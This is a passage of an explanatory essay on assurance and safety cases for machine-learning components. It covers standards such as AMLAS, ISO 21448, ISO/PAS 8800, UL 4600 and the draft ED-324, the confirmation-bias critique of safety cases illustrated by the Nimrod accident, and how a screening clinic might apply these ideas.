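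The safety case also has to state which events would end its top claim before its end date. A new software version, a different camera or a positive predictive value below 10% would each do so, and the service would then drop to a lower level of reliance.

### What engineering standards ask about scope

A clinic can take this structure from AMLAS, free guidance that the University of York published in 2021. It guides engineers through an assurance case for a machine-learning component in six stages. The first stage defines the component's role and operating environment, and the later ones cover safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers have to show that the data are relevant to the intended environment and complete enough to cover it. Relevance would be hard to show for photographs from camera A if the service used camera B. AMLAS is voluntary, and someone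 else must supply the safety analysis of the wider system that it depends on.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from road vehicle systems that haven't malfunctioned but aren't good enough for the situation. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the specific circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour, and must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A stationary car at night on a fast road was a triggering condition for the Fords, and a driver looking at a phone was foreseeable misuse. The standard separates known dangerous situations from unknown ones and requires engineers to reduce the risk from both, but following it can't establish that they have found every unknown one.

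ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to define the range of inputs the AI must handle, show that their data represent that range, build an assurance argument, and keep checking the argument once the vehicles are on the road. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of ISO document, so its requirements may still change.

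UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and its third edition dates from 2023. Its central requirement is a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. The maker must define the operational design domain and explain how the product stays safe when it leaves that domain, including unexpectedly. The maker must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption in the case. The standard is adaptable because it sets no minimum performance level, but a poor safety case can also follow its structure.

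Aviation is further behind with machine learning, partly because its existing standards require developers to trace each line of code to a requirement, and a trained network has no lines of code that can be traced this way. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, are preparing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The drafting committee's approach is to define an operational design domain for the machine-learning part as well as the whole system, and to judge the data against the machine-learning part's domain.

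That standard still seems to be a draft. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed 31 December 2026. An aircraft maker can use the draft to prepare but can't yet cite it as a finished standard.

These documents were mostly written for vehicles, aircraft and other engineered systems, so a clinic or software company would be using them voluntarily. UL 4600's question about leaving the domain is probably the best one to borrow, because a typical validation study doesn't address it.

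### Whether assurance cases invite confirmation bias

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them set out to prove that a system is safe, and people who look for support for a conclusion usually find it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, because that is how they find hazards they hadn't thought of.

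The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had also left about 40% of the hazards open.

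A screening service could easily make the same mistake. After two years with camera A and no reported problems, staff may see the safety case for camera B as a formality. Those two years are weak evidence even for camera A, since most of the people the software missed would not have come back yet.

Defenders of assurance cases acknowledge the danger. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed measuring confidence by how many defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) the authors have eliminated, rather than how much supporting evidence they have collected. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment. Defenders can also point out that a checklist has the same weakness and hides the reasoning, whereas an outsider can read and challenge a written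 argument.

These replies are sensible, but there is little experimental evidence that any of them works. A list of defeaters can be as selective as a list of evidence, because people most easily think of the doubts they can answer. Burton also argues that quantitative arguments can't be enough alone, because both the targets and the proof of meeting them are uncertain.

Leveson seems right that someone other than the people who wrote the case should write the doubts about it. The screening service could ask a specialist from another hospital to spend a week with camera B and ordinary staff, looking for people whom the software would wrongly clear. The specialist should have no stake in the launch and should be able to lower the level of reliance without asking the people who wrote the case.
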